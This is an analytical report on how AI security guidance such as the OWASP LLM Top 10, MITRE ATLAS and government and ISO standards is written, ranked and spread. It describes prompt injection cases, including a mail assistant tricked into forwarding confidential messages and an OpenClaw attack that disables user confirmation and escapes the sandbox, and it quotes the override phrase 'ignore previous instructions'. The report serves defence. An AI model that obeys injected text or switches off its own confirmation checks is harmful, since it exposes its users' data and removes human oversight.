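# How practitioner-written AI security guidance spreads, and whether it converges on good practice

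## What AI security guidance is and who writes it

AI security guidance is published advice on protecting AI systems from attackers. Much of the recent advice concerns software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Volunteers, companies, research centres, government agencies and standards committees write the guidance. Hardly any of it has legal force, but security teams and developers use it when they decide what to test and build.

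### An assistant that reads the mail

An LLM application is software that sends a developer's instructions and other text to a language model and uses the output. One example is an e-mail assistant that a company gives its staff. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the assistant collects them, puts the developer's instructions on top, sends all the text to the model and displays the response. An AI agent is an LLM application that can act through tools. The e-mail assistant would be an agent if it could also send mail, because the model's output could then contain a command that the surrounding software carries out.

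Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model do something the application's developer did not intend. It works because the developer's instructions and strangers' messages reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts which token comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with databases, where a technique called the parameterised query keeps a user's input apart from the command, so that the database can never run the input as an instruction. Current language models enforce no such boundary, so a model may act on an instruction that an attacker writes into an e-mail. Practitioners call prompt injection indirect when the text arrives in a document or message that the attacker has left for the system to process.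 In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview.

The damage can be worse for the mail assistant. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a risk list from the volunteer-led Open Worldwide Application Security Project, describes a developer who wants only summaries but picks a mail extension that can also send messages. A malicious incoming message then causes the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Real products have had similar flaws. In June 2025 the developer and blogger Simon Willison described one, since fixed, that let attackers extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant. He counted it as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products (Willison, 2025).

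A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack. The obvious one here is to choose an extension that cannot send mail. This applies least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the access its task requires. If the company wants the assistant to send mail, OWASP (2023) recommends that the user approve each message before it is sent. Logging is also a control. Attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, so David C suggests watching the logs for failed tool calls.

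David C also cites a stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, which is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The assistant could then no longer send messages from the employee's account once it had opened a message from outside. This is sound security, but it would remove much of what the company wanted the product for.

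A guardrail is a filter or classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of a model. The glossary of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) defines the word more broadly, as any predefined constraint on a system's outputs and behaviour. On the mail assistant, a crude guardrail might block messages containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions". David C is wary of this approach because an attacker can keep rephrasing the same request, and he tells readers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. A guardrail makes a successful injection less likely, while removing the assistant's send function limits the harm if one succeeds. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection can never be fully fixed. If so, a company that buys only a filter has not addressed the larger part of the problem, which is the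 harm from injections that succeed.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. If the company trains its assistant further on an archive of old mail to teach it the house style, someone who can slip messages into that archive can change how the finished model behaves. OWASP's 2023 definition covers tampering at any stage of training, including later fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples. A poisoned model carries the defect into every conversation, whereas an injected instruction takes effect when the application feeds it to the model. The UK government warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and wants them to record where and when they obtained public training data. When someone reports a poisoned source, a developer can use that record to check whether the model was trained on it, though the record doesn't prevent the attack.

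### Five kinds of document

Advice on a system like this one comes in five main kinds of document. Several are frameworks, meaning guidance that organises risks, attacks or controls into a fixed, named structure.

A ranked risk list reflects a judgement about which risks matter most. The best-known example is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications (the OWASP LLM Top 10). OWASP (2026) credits the latest edition to hundreds of experts and says its generative AI project has more than 30,000 members. It counts those members on LinkedIn, so the figure is a better guide to the list's audience than to its authorship. Security vendors sponsor the project and contribute to the list. OWASP (2026) addresses the new edition to developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers, none of whom is obliged to follow it. The mail assistant falls under at least two of the list's ten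 headings, prompt injection and excessive agency.

An attack catalogue records what attackers can do and how, without ranking the attacks. The main one for AI is MITRE ATLAS, published by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal) and technique (the method), and links them to documented examples, according to *Securing AI Systems*, a survey from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025). Prompt injection, for instance, is listed as AML.T0051. The catalogue is for security professionals who plan tests or assess risks, and nobody has to use it. *Securing AI Systems* identifies five attacks missing from ATLAS, including prompt stealing, and notes that the OWASP list has little on attackers' capabilities and mostly leaves out AI systems other than LLMs. Because both documents are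 incomplete, an attack's absence from either one doesn't mean a company is safe from it.

Vendor frameworks come from companies that sell AI or security products. Google's Secure AI Framework, released in June 2023, is an early example. It is voluntary and written for organisations that build or deploy AI. A vendor's commercial interest and its experience of running large systems, which few volunteers can match, both affect how much weight its advice deserves.

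A government guideline or code of practice sets out what a public authority thinks organisations ought to do. The UK code, published on 31 January 2025, has thirteen principles for developers, operators who deploy AI systems, and data custodians. It uses law-like wording, with "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the code is voluntary, so "shall" binds only those who choose to adopt it. One provision that applies directly to the mail assistant requires developers and operators to ensure that an AI system has permissions on other systems only "as required for functionality", and to assess the risk of those permissions. OWASP's advice to use a read-only mail extension is based on the same idea, but it gives a specific step rather than a result to achieve. In this report, "actionable practice" means advice that states a specific step, which a good deal of AI security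 guidance does not do.

A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body adopts through drafts, comments and national ballots. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, jointly published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026 for organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2026). According to ISO27001security, an independent site about security standards, the document gives about a page to each threat, covering its nature, its consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it (*ISO/IEC 27090*). This standard too is guidance, which no organisation has to follow unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

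CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18282, is meant to support the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act. If the finished text becomes a harmonised standard, which requires a citation in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it may legally presume that their systems meet the requirements it covers, as the Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* explains. Companies could still show compliance by other means. The draft's cover carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice.

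Other standards work falls between these cases. ETSI, a European standards organisation for information and communications technology, issued *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a technical specification, which needs no national vote. ETSI (2026) then announced a full European Standard on the same subject, EN 304 223.

### Who published first

| Date | Document | Publisher | Kind |
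|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, forerunner of ATLAS | MITRE, Microsoft and others | Attack catalogue |
| 2021 | ATLAS | MITRE | Attack catalogue |
| June 2023 | Secure AI Framework | Google | Vendor framework |
| August 2023 | LLM Top 10, first edition | OWASP | Ranked risk list |
| November 2023 | Guidelines for secure AI development | NCSC, with 19 international partners endorsing | Government guideline |
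| November 2024 | LLM Top 10, 2025 edition | OWASP | Ranked risk list |
| January 2025 | Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | UK government | Government code |
| April 2025 | TS 104 223 | ETSI | Technical specification |
| January 2026 | EN 304 223 | ETSI | Formal standard |
| May 2026 | prEN 18282 | CEN-CENELEC | Draft standard, out for comment |
| August 2026 | LLM Top 10, 2026 edition | OWASP | Ranked risk list |
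| October 2026 | ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO/IEC | Formal standard |

OWASP had issued three editions of its list by the time ISO/IEC 27090 appeared. The standards bodies finished last, although work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, according to ISO27001security, the year before anyone drafted the OWASP list. The standard took about four years. The OWASP list went from one person's draft in the spring of 2023 to version 1.0 by 3 August, when *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!* (Paganini, 2023) reported its release. Much of the gap in the table therefore comes from how long formal procedure takes, and it doesn't show that the committees had missed the problem.

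People had noticed that LLMs were vulnerable to prompt injection by the summer of 2022, when Willison and others coined the term and ChatGPT was not yet public (The Economist, quoted in Willison, 2025). In the rush to adopt LLMs in late 2022 and 2023, businesses added them to their operations faster than anyone could establish comprehensive security protocols, and developers were left with "scattered resources", according to OWASP's 2023 edition. Steve Wilson, who started the OWASP list, recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that in the spring of 2023 there was a fairly large body of work on AI security in general but very little organised research on LLMs. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* noted at the time that the companies that made the models were not leading the effort to fill this gap.

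OWASP was also early with guidance on agents. It published a separate top ten for agentic applications in December 2025, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, ten months before the first edition of ISO/IEC 27090. Jason Rebholz, chief executive of the security company Evoke Security, says that OWASP's research was "one of the only resources that existed" when he began looking into how to secure agents. His company sponsors the project and the remark comes from OWASP's own press release, which makes it weaker evidence, but the dates are consistent with it.

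Security teams also needed something to cite. An engineer who wants to remove the send function from a popular assistant has to persuade a product manager, and a published list with a known name on it is more persuasive than a personal opinion. It is hard to establish how often engineers cite such lists for this purpose, but officials do so in print. David C supports the case for taking prompt injection seriously by noting that OWASP ranks it first. The UK government cites OWASP material under ten of the thirteen principles in its code, often next to documents from MITRE, Microsoft, Google or Cisco.

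Even with all the documents in the table, people in the field still want help finding advice they can trust. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society, and reports that the gap between adopting AI and being ready to secure it is still widening. Participants rated a curated hub of trusted tools and guidance as the most cost-effective thing the field could build. The paper also calls for technical standards and a common terminology. Some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that would profit from such standards.

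That leaves two questions. The first is how advice that almost nobody has to follow comes to shape the controls that companies run. After volunteers vote on a risk, the advice passes through vendors, auditors, committees and buyers, any of whom may change it or drop it before a company adopts a control such as removing a send button.

The second question is whether agreement among the authors is a reason to trust them. In AI security, convergence can mean agreement on vocabulary, on risks, on recommended controls or on the controls actually deployed. Two companies may both use the term prompt injection, rank it as their top risk and endorse least privilege, yet one then removes its AI system's send function while the other buys a filter. Agreement on paper is also weak evidence if one author took the point from another. When the NCSC's expert and the UK government both refer their readers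 to OWASP, three publishers agree, but perhaps only one of them made the judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first again in 2026, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. They may be right, since the flaw is real and incidents can go unrecorded. But a dozen documents that repeat the ranking strengthen the case for it only if some of their authors checked it themselves.

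## How OWASP's list of LLM risks is written and ranked

Readers downloaded the 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, according to OWASP. The order of the list matters because a security team with a limited budget may well start at the top and work down. Volunteers decided the order of the first two editions by voting. They voted again for the third, but OWASP also counted recorded incidents and gave the count a quarter of the weight. Two risks, prompt injection and misinformation, ranked very differently in the vote and the count, and OWASP's explanation for the low number of prompt injection incidents is open to doubt.

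### The first two editions

In spring 2023, Steve Wilson, now a product executive at the security company Exabeam, collected papers and blog posts on LLM vulnerabilities and summarised them with ChatGPT. He gave ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's existing top ten for web applications and asked it to draft a similar list for LLMs. In his O'Reilly book, Wilson recalls sending the draft to Jeff Williams, an OWASP founder who had written the first web list in 2001, without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. Wilson wanted to know whether the new list looked novel and worth pursuing, and Williams encouraged him.

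The LLM list also took its length of ten from the web list. Williams wrote the web list for developers, most of whom had little idea how to build a secure web application, and a short ranking suits such readers. But they don't see the risk that came eleventh, however close the vote was.

Most of the content came from a much larger group. OWASP describes a team of nearly 500 experts for the 2023 edition, with more than 125 active contributors. They came from AI and security companies, software vendors, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities. They brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 distinct threats. Wilson's draft may have influenced what they proposed, but it listed only ten risks, so most of the 43 can't have come from it. The group cut the list to ten over several rounds of voting, and sub-teams then revised each entry and put it out for public review.

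In the first vote, voters had very little evidence about actual attacks, so they were forecasting. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the project first drew up the list. That slightly overstates the point, since people had been demonstrating prompt injection since 2022, but a demonstration doesn't show how often attackers use a method.

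For the 2025 edition, published in November 2024, volunteers voted on existing entries and new proposals, merged some that overlapped and ranked the result. They added system prompt leakage, in which an attacker extracts the developer's standing instructions to the model. They also added vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern the databases many applications use to fetch documents for a prompt. They combined denial of service and model theft into a broader entry, unbounded consumption, and dropped insecure plugin design, much of which the entry on excessive agency now covers. Sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth place to second. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from second to fifth.

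Merging entries can affect the ranking, because the combined entry may collect support from everyone who worried about either part. Rankings from different editions are therefore only roughly comparable.

### The 2026 edition

According to ReversingLabs, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents for the third edition from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database. Vulnerability databases list flaws in particular products, mainly so that users know what to fix, and may include flaws that nobody has exploited. An AI-harm database collects reports of damage involving AI, often with no attacker.

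The team built classifiers, programs that sort each record by type of risk. The classifiers sorted 6,639 records and left out the other 1,075, about one in seven, because they lacked enough detail. Wilson says this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions. The quality of the count depends on the classifiers as well as the number of records, and an error rate measured against human readers would show how far to trust it.

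The vote still made up three-quarters of the score. The project's leaders speak of hundreds of practitioners, which is an imprecise figure for a vote with that much weight. It would also help to know the voters' jobs, since someone who tests chatbots may worry about different risks from someone who runs a company's cloud accounts.

The table follows the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The 2025 ranks come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by Invicti, which sells web security testing. The 2023 ranks are those of the closest entries in the 2023 edition.

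| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | 2023 rank | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 6 | none |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | 8 | up 3 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | 5 | down 1 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | 3 | down 1 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | 4 (denial of service), 10 (model theft) | up 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | 9 (overreliance) | up 2 |
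| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (system prompt leakage) | no entry | down 1 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | no entry | down 1 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | 2 | down 5 |

Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest climb on the list, but unbounded consumption rose further.

OWASP also changed what several entries cover. Unbounded consumption now centres on attackers who use very few resources of their own to trigger heavy computation. Misinformation now includes wrong output that triggers an action in other software. System prompt leakage became hidden context exposure, which also covers tool descriptions, retrieved documents and anything else the user doesn't see. A broader entry can attract more votes and records even if the underlying risk hasn't changed. Improper output handling also became broader, but it fell five places. Advait Patel, who created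 an OWASP tool called DockSec, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe".

Excessive agency ranked near the top in both the vote and the incident records. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, a password-management company, attributes its rise to the spread of agents with memory, tools and access to files. If he is right, which is plausible, the incident count reflects how many agents companies run as well as how risky each one is. A firm whose only LLM application is a chatbot without tools has little reason to rank excessive agency third.

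Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the high ranking for another reason. He argues that a system needs enough agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting that agency could leave a company less secure. His argument challenges the remedy but doesn't cast doubt on the incidents. A company could also let an agent propose repairs while a person or a separate program decides whether to apply them.

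Eric, a security blogger on the Taiwanese site iThome, found the new edition of the list on OWASP's resources page, dated 3 August 2026 there and 4 August on its cover. On 12 August the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, so anyone who checked only that page would have seen the old ranking.

### What a quarter of the weight can do

The project's leaders gave two reasons for letting the vote dominate, according to ReversingLabs. They see the list as an expression of consensus, and they feared that one noisy year of incident records might wrongly outweigh practitioners' collective view. They gave the incident records enough weight to move an entry by a tier where the records and the vote were far apart, but not enough to rewrite the list on their own.

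An example with invented scores, not OWASP's, shows how strong this protection is. Suppose each risk gets two scores from 0 to 100, one for the vote and one for incidents. Prompt injection scores 100 on the vote and 0 on incidents, while misinformation scores low on the vote and high on incidents.

| Risk (invented scores) | Vote | Incidents | Total with incidents at 25% | Total with incidents at 50% |
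|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 0 | 75 | 50 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 | 60 |

When incidents get 25% of the weight, prompt injection easily scores higher than misinformation. If incidents get a share *w* of the weight, prompt injection scores 100(1 − *w*) and misinformation scores 30(1 − *w*) + 90*w*, or 30 + 60*w*. The scores are equal when 70 = 160*w*, so misinformation overtakes prompt injection only if incidents get more than 70/160, or about 44%, of the weight.

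By the same algebra, when incidents carry 25% of the weight, an entry stays ahead of a rival as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in incidents. The largest possible deficit is 100 points, so a lead of more than 33.3 points in the vote is enough regardless of the incident data. If practitioners preferred prompt injection by that much, it would have finished first with any incident record. The incident data could still decide the order of lower entries that were close in the vote.

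The result also depends heavily on how OWASP turned counts into scores. In the example, 90 means close to the highest incident score. If the score were instead a risk's percentage of all records, and misinformation accounted for 20% of them, the gap in incident scores would shrink from 90 points to 20, and the same quarter-weight would have far less influence. The order would then flip only if incidents weighed more than 70/90, about 78%.

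OWASP's worry about a noisy year is reasonable for a first attempt. Random variation tends to average out over more years, so the project could gradually give incident data more weight. But OWASP attributes the low number of injection incidents to public records that consistently understate the risk, and more years of the same records wouldn't fix that. If that explanation is right, OWASP should correct the count for prompt injection specifically, because a low weight for incidents also discards good information about the other nine entries.

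### Whether strong defence explains the low injection count

If OWASP had ranked the risks by incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten, but it could still have accounted for a fair number of cases. At least ten other categories must have had as many records or more, so if each of the 6,639 records counted toward only one category, prompt injection could have had anywhere from zero to 603 of them (about 9%).

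OWASP attributes the low counts for injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and tells readers that the low counts mean the defences are working.

An attack can go unreported because a company's defenses stopped it. Suppose a company has removed the send function from its e-mail assistant, and an attacker's message arrives with a hidden instruction to forward confidential mail. The model tries to follow the instruction but can't send anything. Nobody files a report, though the attack would have succeeded against a less careful company.

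It is harder to believe that defences account for most of the missing incidents, partly because the same people describe large gaps in them. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo says that every mitigation lowers the probability of an attack, but not to zero. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route. Despite these gaps, the defences would have to be keeping nearly all successful injections out of the public record.

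Incidents of excessive agency aren't scarce, and this weakens one reply OWASP could make. The reply is that later defences hide prompt injection by limiting what a fooled model can do, as the missing send function did. But the advice against excessive agency consists largely of the same controls, namely fewer tools and narrower permissions. If companies had applied them widely enough to hide prompt injection, incidents of excessive agency should be scarce too. Perhaps careful companies contain their agents and careless ones have the excessive agency incidents, but then the careless companies should suffer injections as well, and some of those should reach the databases.

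Sensitive information disclosure raises a similar difficulty, because its vote and incident record match closely even though security teams have been spending money on preventing leaks since long before LLMs. The defence effect can explain why injection is different only if companies defend against it much more successfully than against leaks. OWASP has given no figures on whether they do.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, described the general problem in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2016). A successful attack proves that a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. Herley concludes that nobody can refute the claim that a given measure is necessary for security. If a company goes without the measure and nothing happens, the measure's advocates can say the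 company has been lucky so far. New attacks therefore add to the list of required measures, and no observation removes any. He argues that this also leaves the field without a systematic way to rank measures, because the choice depends on whose assumptions seem more convincing.

OWASP ranks prompt injection first. The incident count was low, and OWASP took that as a sign of heavy investment in defence, which supports the ranking. A high count would also have supported it, so the incident data did little to test the ranking.

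But Herley's argument doesn't rule out the defence effect. He was writing about claims that a measure is necessary, which no observation can contradict. OWASP is claiming that weaker defences would lead to more injection incidents, which someone with the right data could check.

### Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

Companies may not report injections. A company first has to notice the attack and then publish what happened, and in the case of the mail assistant, its logs might show only that an employee's assistant forwarded some messages. Even public cases can be missing from a database. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, criticized a news article that used database counts to announce a surge in SQL injection. He pointed out that CVE, the catalogue that supplies the US National Vulnerability Database, doesn't promise to cover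 every public disclosure. Coverage may have improved since 2015, but the same caution applies to counts of LLM flaws.

Under-reporting could explain injection's low rank only if it affected injection more than other risks, which is quite possible. A leak of personal data often triggers a legal duty to notify someone, but an injection that leaks nothing usually doesn't. When an injection does cause a leak, the report may describe the leak but include little about how it began.

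The databases may also be badly suited to recording prompt injection. They work best for a defect in one version of one product, which the vendor can fix with an update. Prompt injection is a weakness of language models in general, and many records will describe the damage or the faulty component instead. A diagram in OWASP's 2026 edition arranges the ten risks in rings, with the attacker's entry points on the outside, amplifiers such as excessive agency in the middle, and the final impacts at the centre. A single attack can pass through all three rings. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that Willison described, for example, involved both an injection and a leak, so a classifier could reasonably file it under either heading. If OWASP's classifiers chose one label per record and tended to pick the outcome, they would have counted many prompt injection cases under other entries.

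A separate public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, compiled by the developer emmanuelgjr, gives an idea of how much such rules matter. One incident can carry several OWASP labels, and the dataset includes real attacks, published vulnerabilities, attacks that researchers have demonstrated, and findings from authorised tests. It also has one entry for each probe in garak, a program from NVIDIA that scans language models for weaknesses. Many of garak's probes are attempts at injection, so counting them raises the total for prompt injection even though these entries have no victims. Someone who counted only confirmed attacks, with one label each, could get a very different ranking from the same year's events.

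Injection attacks may also still be uncommon. Criminals have other methods that work well, such as using stolen passwords, and may not need a new one. Prompt injection could deserve first place even then, because a count of incidents doesn't measure how much damage they do. But the argument for first place would then be about severity, and OWASP would not need to rely on the defence effect.

These explanations make different predictions.

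| Explanation | Data that would test it | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence keeps the count low | Attempted and successful injections at companies with strong and weak controls | Similar numbers of attempts, but many more successes where controls are weak |
| Companies don't report injections | Confidential case files from insurers or incident-response firms | Injection makes up a much larger share of the private files than of public records |
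| Databases or classifiers hide injections | A sample of OWASP's records in which human readers mark every cause | Many cases under disclosure or excessive agency began with an injection |
| Attacks are uncommon | Logs of attempted injections from many companies | Few attempts, even where controls are weak |

A simple comparison of reported injections could make the best-defended companies look the worst, because companies with good security also tend to have better monitoring and may detect injections that others miss. Researchers could avoid this by sending the same test messages to companies with strong and weak controls and recording what happened.

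The easiest first step would be to read a sample of the incident records OWASP already has. With a random sample of 400, reviewers could estimate the share of incidents that began with an injection to within about five percentage points. They should also read the 1,075 records that the classifiers could not sort, because a vague report that someone manipulated a chatbot might lack the detail needed to classify it. Even the highest possible count of injections among the classified records is below 1,075. More than one of the explanations may be partly right.

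### Why misinformation moved up

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' votes but near the top in the incident record. It ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025. In the invented example, half of misinformation's 45 points come from incidents, so incidents can make a large difference to an entry with few votes even though they carry only a quarter of the weight.

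OWASP thinks the voters' view of this risk is out of date. In 2025 its entry dealt mostly with people trusting fluent answers too much. Model output now also triggers tool calls, goes into production code and directs other agents, so in OWASP's words "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

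That example involves no attacker, which suggests another reason for the gap. Practitioners who vote on security risks may well think that ordinary wrong answers are outside their responsibility, but there is no reason to exclude such cases from a harm database. The gap would then come from different definitions of a security risk, and the voters could be well aware of how often models get things wrong.

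OWASP could check this by counting misinformation cases separately in each source. If they are common in the vulnerability databases too, the voters have probably underestimated misinformation. If nearly all of them come from the harm database, its high position depends heavily on OWASP's decision to include that database. OWASP could also count how many of the cases involved software taking a wrong action, since it believes voters have missed that change.

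OWASP followed the votes on prompt injection and the records on misinformation. Both judgements may be correct, but OWASP explained each gap between votes and records after seeing the results, when an explanation is easy to find. For the next edition, it could state in advance which risks it expects public records to understate, and roughly by how much, so that a wrong prediction would count against its explanation.

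### How much depends on the order

For many decisions a risk's rank makes little difference, because OWASP recommends the same controls for several of the risks. Eric read the recommended mitigations for all ten and found that those for six are largely based on three principles: give each component the least privilege it needs, check permissions outside the model, and validate output before other software uses it. The six are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. If OWASP had dropped prompt injection from the list, a company following the guidance for the other five would still have had good reason to remove the send function from its mail assistant.

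This fits the 2026 edition's main advice, which is to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when they do. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login and access software, told ReversingLabs that a developer working from the list should spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. His company sells products for limiting access, but his reasoning doesn't depend on them. Prompt injection's rank matters most when deciding how much to spend on measures that address only injection, such as input filters.

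Misinformation is different because narrow permissions don't make an answer true. OWASP's recommendations for it, as listed by Infosecurity Magazine, include grounding answers in current, authoritative sources and verifying claims before anything acts on them. A company that runs out of money after addressing the first five entries will have paid for neither measure, so it matters a good deal to that company whether misinformation belongs in seventh place or, as the incident records suggest, near the top.

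## How MITRE ATLAS turns reported attacks into a catalogue

MITRE's analysts build ATLAS from reports of attacks on AI systems, not from a vote like OWASP's. They break each attack into steps and give each kind of step a number. The reports range from thefts by criminals to laboratory experiments. Since September 2025 MITRE has graded the evidence that each kind of attack works, but the grades don't cover the defences ATLAS lists.

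### What the catalogue contains

ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage of an attack. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. When an attacker gets the mail assistant to forward confidential messages, the tactic is Exfiltration (getting data out) and the technique is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, because the data leaves through one of the agent's tools. A case study describes one attack as a series of techniques. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) defines a mitigation as a security concept or class of technology that can keep a technique from succeeding. One mitigation for exfiltration through tools is to have a person approve the agent's actions.

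MITRE copied this structure from ATT&CK, its older and much larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATT&CK's section on business systems alone had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS correspond to ATT&CK tactics. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers anything from querying a model to holding a full copy of it, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on.

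Because ATLAS follows ATT&CK's layout, an analyst who knows ATT&CK can read it straight away. The familiar layout could also mislead that analyst about the evidence behind the entries: MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as grounded in real-world observations, while many ATLAS entries rest on research or staged attacks.

### From the 2020 matrix to the Secure AI project

In October 2020, MITRE, Microsoft and others published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a page from the security training company CyberDefenders, descriptions of attacks on machine learning had until then been scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary. One of the documented attacks came from Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The team targeted an internal model that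 allocated cloud resources. They built a working copy of the model by sending it many queries, used the copy to find inputs that the model handled badly, and then got the real model to approve resources it should have refused.

MITRE (2021) relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021, with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. By October, it had added two case studies but no techniques (MITRE, 2021).

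The catalogue gained more outside help in 2024, when MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre with corporate members, started the Secure AI project. Its aims included collecting more incidents, writing new case studies and describing mitigations based on documented incidents. Companies could contribute expertise and funding, according to the Center's *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems* (2024). Fifteen organisations took part in the first phase, including Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike and several banks.

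One case study from that phase, ShadowRay, concerns Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many machines. Part of Ray let outsiders start jobs without authorisation. Security scans left this out because people disputed whether it was a flaw or a feature. Unknown attackers exploited it for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion.

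### How an attack on OpenClaw became a technique

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks across its user's systems without continuous supervision. In late January and early February 2026, outside researchers reported four attacks on it. MITRE (2026) turned them into case studies AML.CS0048 to AML.CS0051 in a report dated 9 February, six days after the date it gives for the last attack.

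One of the four takes milliseconds and needs only a single click on a link to a malicious web page. The page connects to the OpenClaw software on the victim's machine, and the attacker uses that connection to change the agent's settings so that it no longer asks the user for confirmation. The attacker then breaks out of the sandbox, the closed-off area where the agent is supposed to run, and executes commands on the computer itself.

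The flaw has a CVE number, which ties it to particular versions of OpenClaw. A technique has to be more general, so that it also fits other products. Three techniques in MITRE's report match the steps of the attack:

| Step | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The victim clicks the link | User Execution: Malicious Link | Execution |
| The attacker switches off confirmation | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Defense Evasion |
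| The attacker leaves the sandbox | Escape to Host | Privilege Escalation |

Modify AI Agent Configuration had been in ATLAS since September 2025, but Malicious Link was new. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's July data file, lists Malicious Link as sub-technique AML.T0011.003 and references the matching ATT&CK technique. The entry's description doesn't name OpenClaw, but gives the example of an agent that accepts connections from any website because it doesn't check where they come from. The file dates the entry to 30 January, two days before the report's date for the attack, so these dates are only a rough guide to the order of events.

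The report lists the mitigations for all three techniques, and for no others, as "Still Under Investigation". It describes how the one-click attack worked, but its table offers no defence against any of the main steps.

Other entries began with a company's own catalogue. In autumn 2025 MITRE adopted 14 techniques and sub-techniques from the AI Agents Attack Matrix, which Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, had compiled from its own research and other published work. They include Modify AI Agent Configuration and the exfiltration technique that fits the mail assistant. In early 2026 another entry, AI Service API, followed a case study of SesameOp, malicious software that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API so that its traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI service. Zenity, which contributed to the case study, says it inspired the new technique.

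### Who decides what goes in

Anyone can propose a case study or comment on an entry by writing to the ATLAS team at MITRE. Companies can also join MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) and work on the catalogue directly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe new workflows that make it easier to propose techniques, mitigations and case studies, but give no criteria for accepting them.

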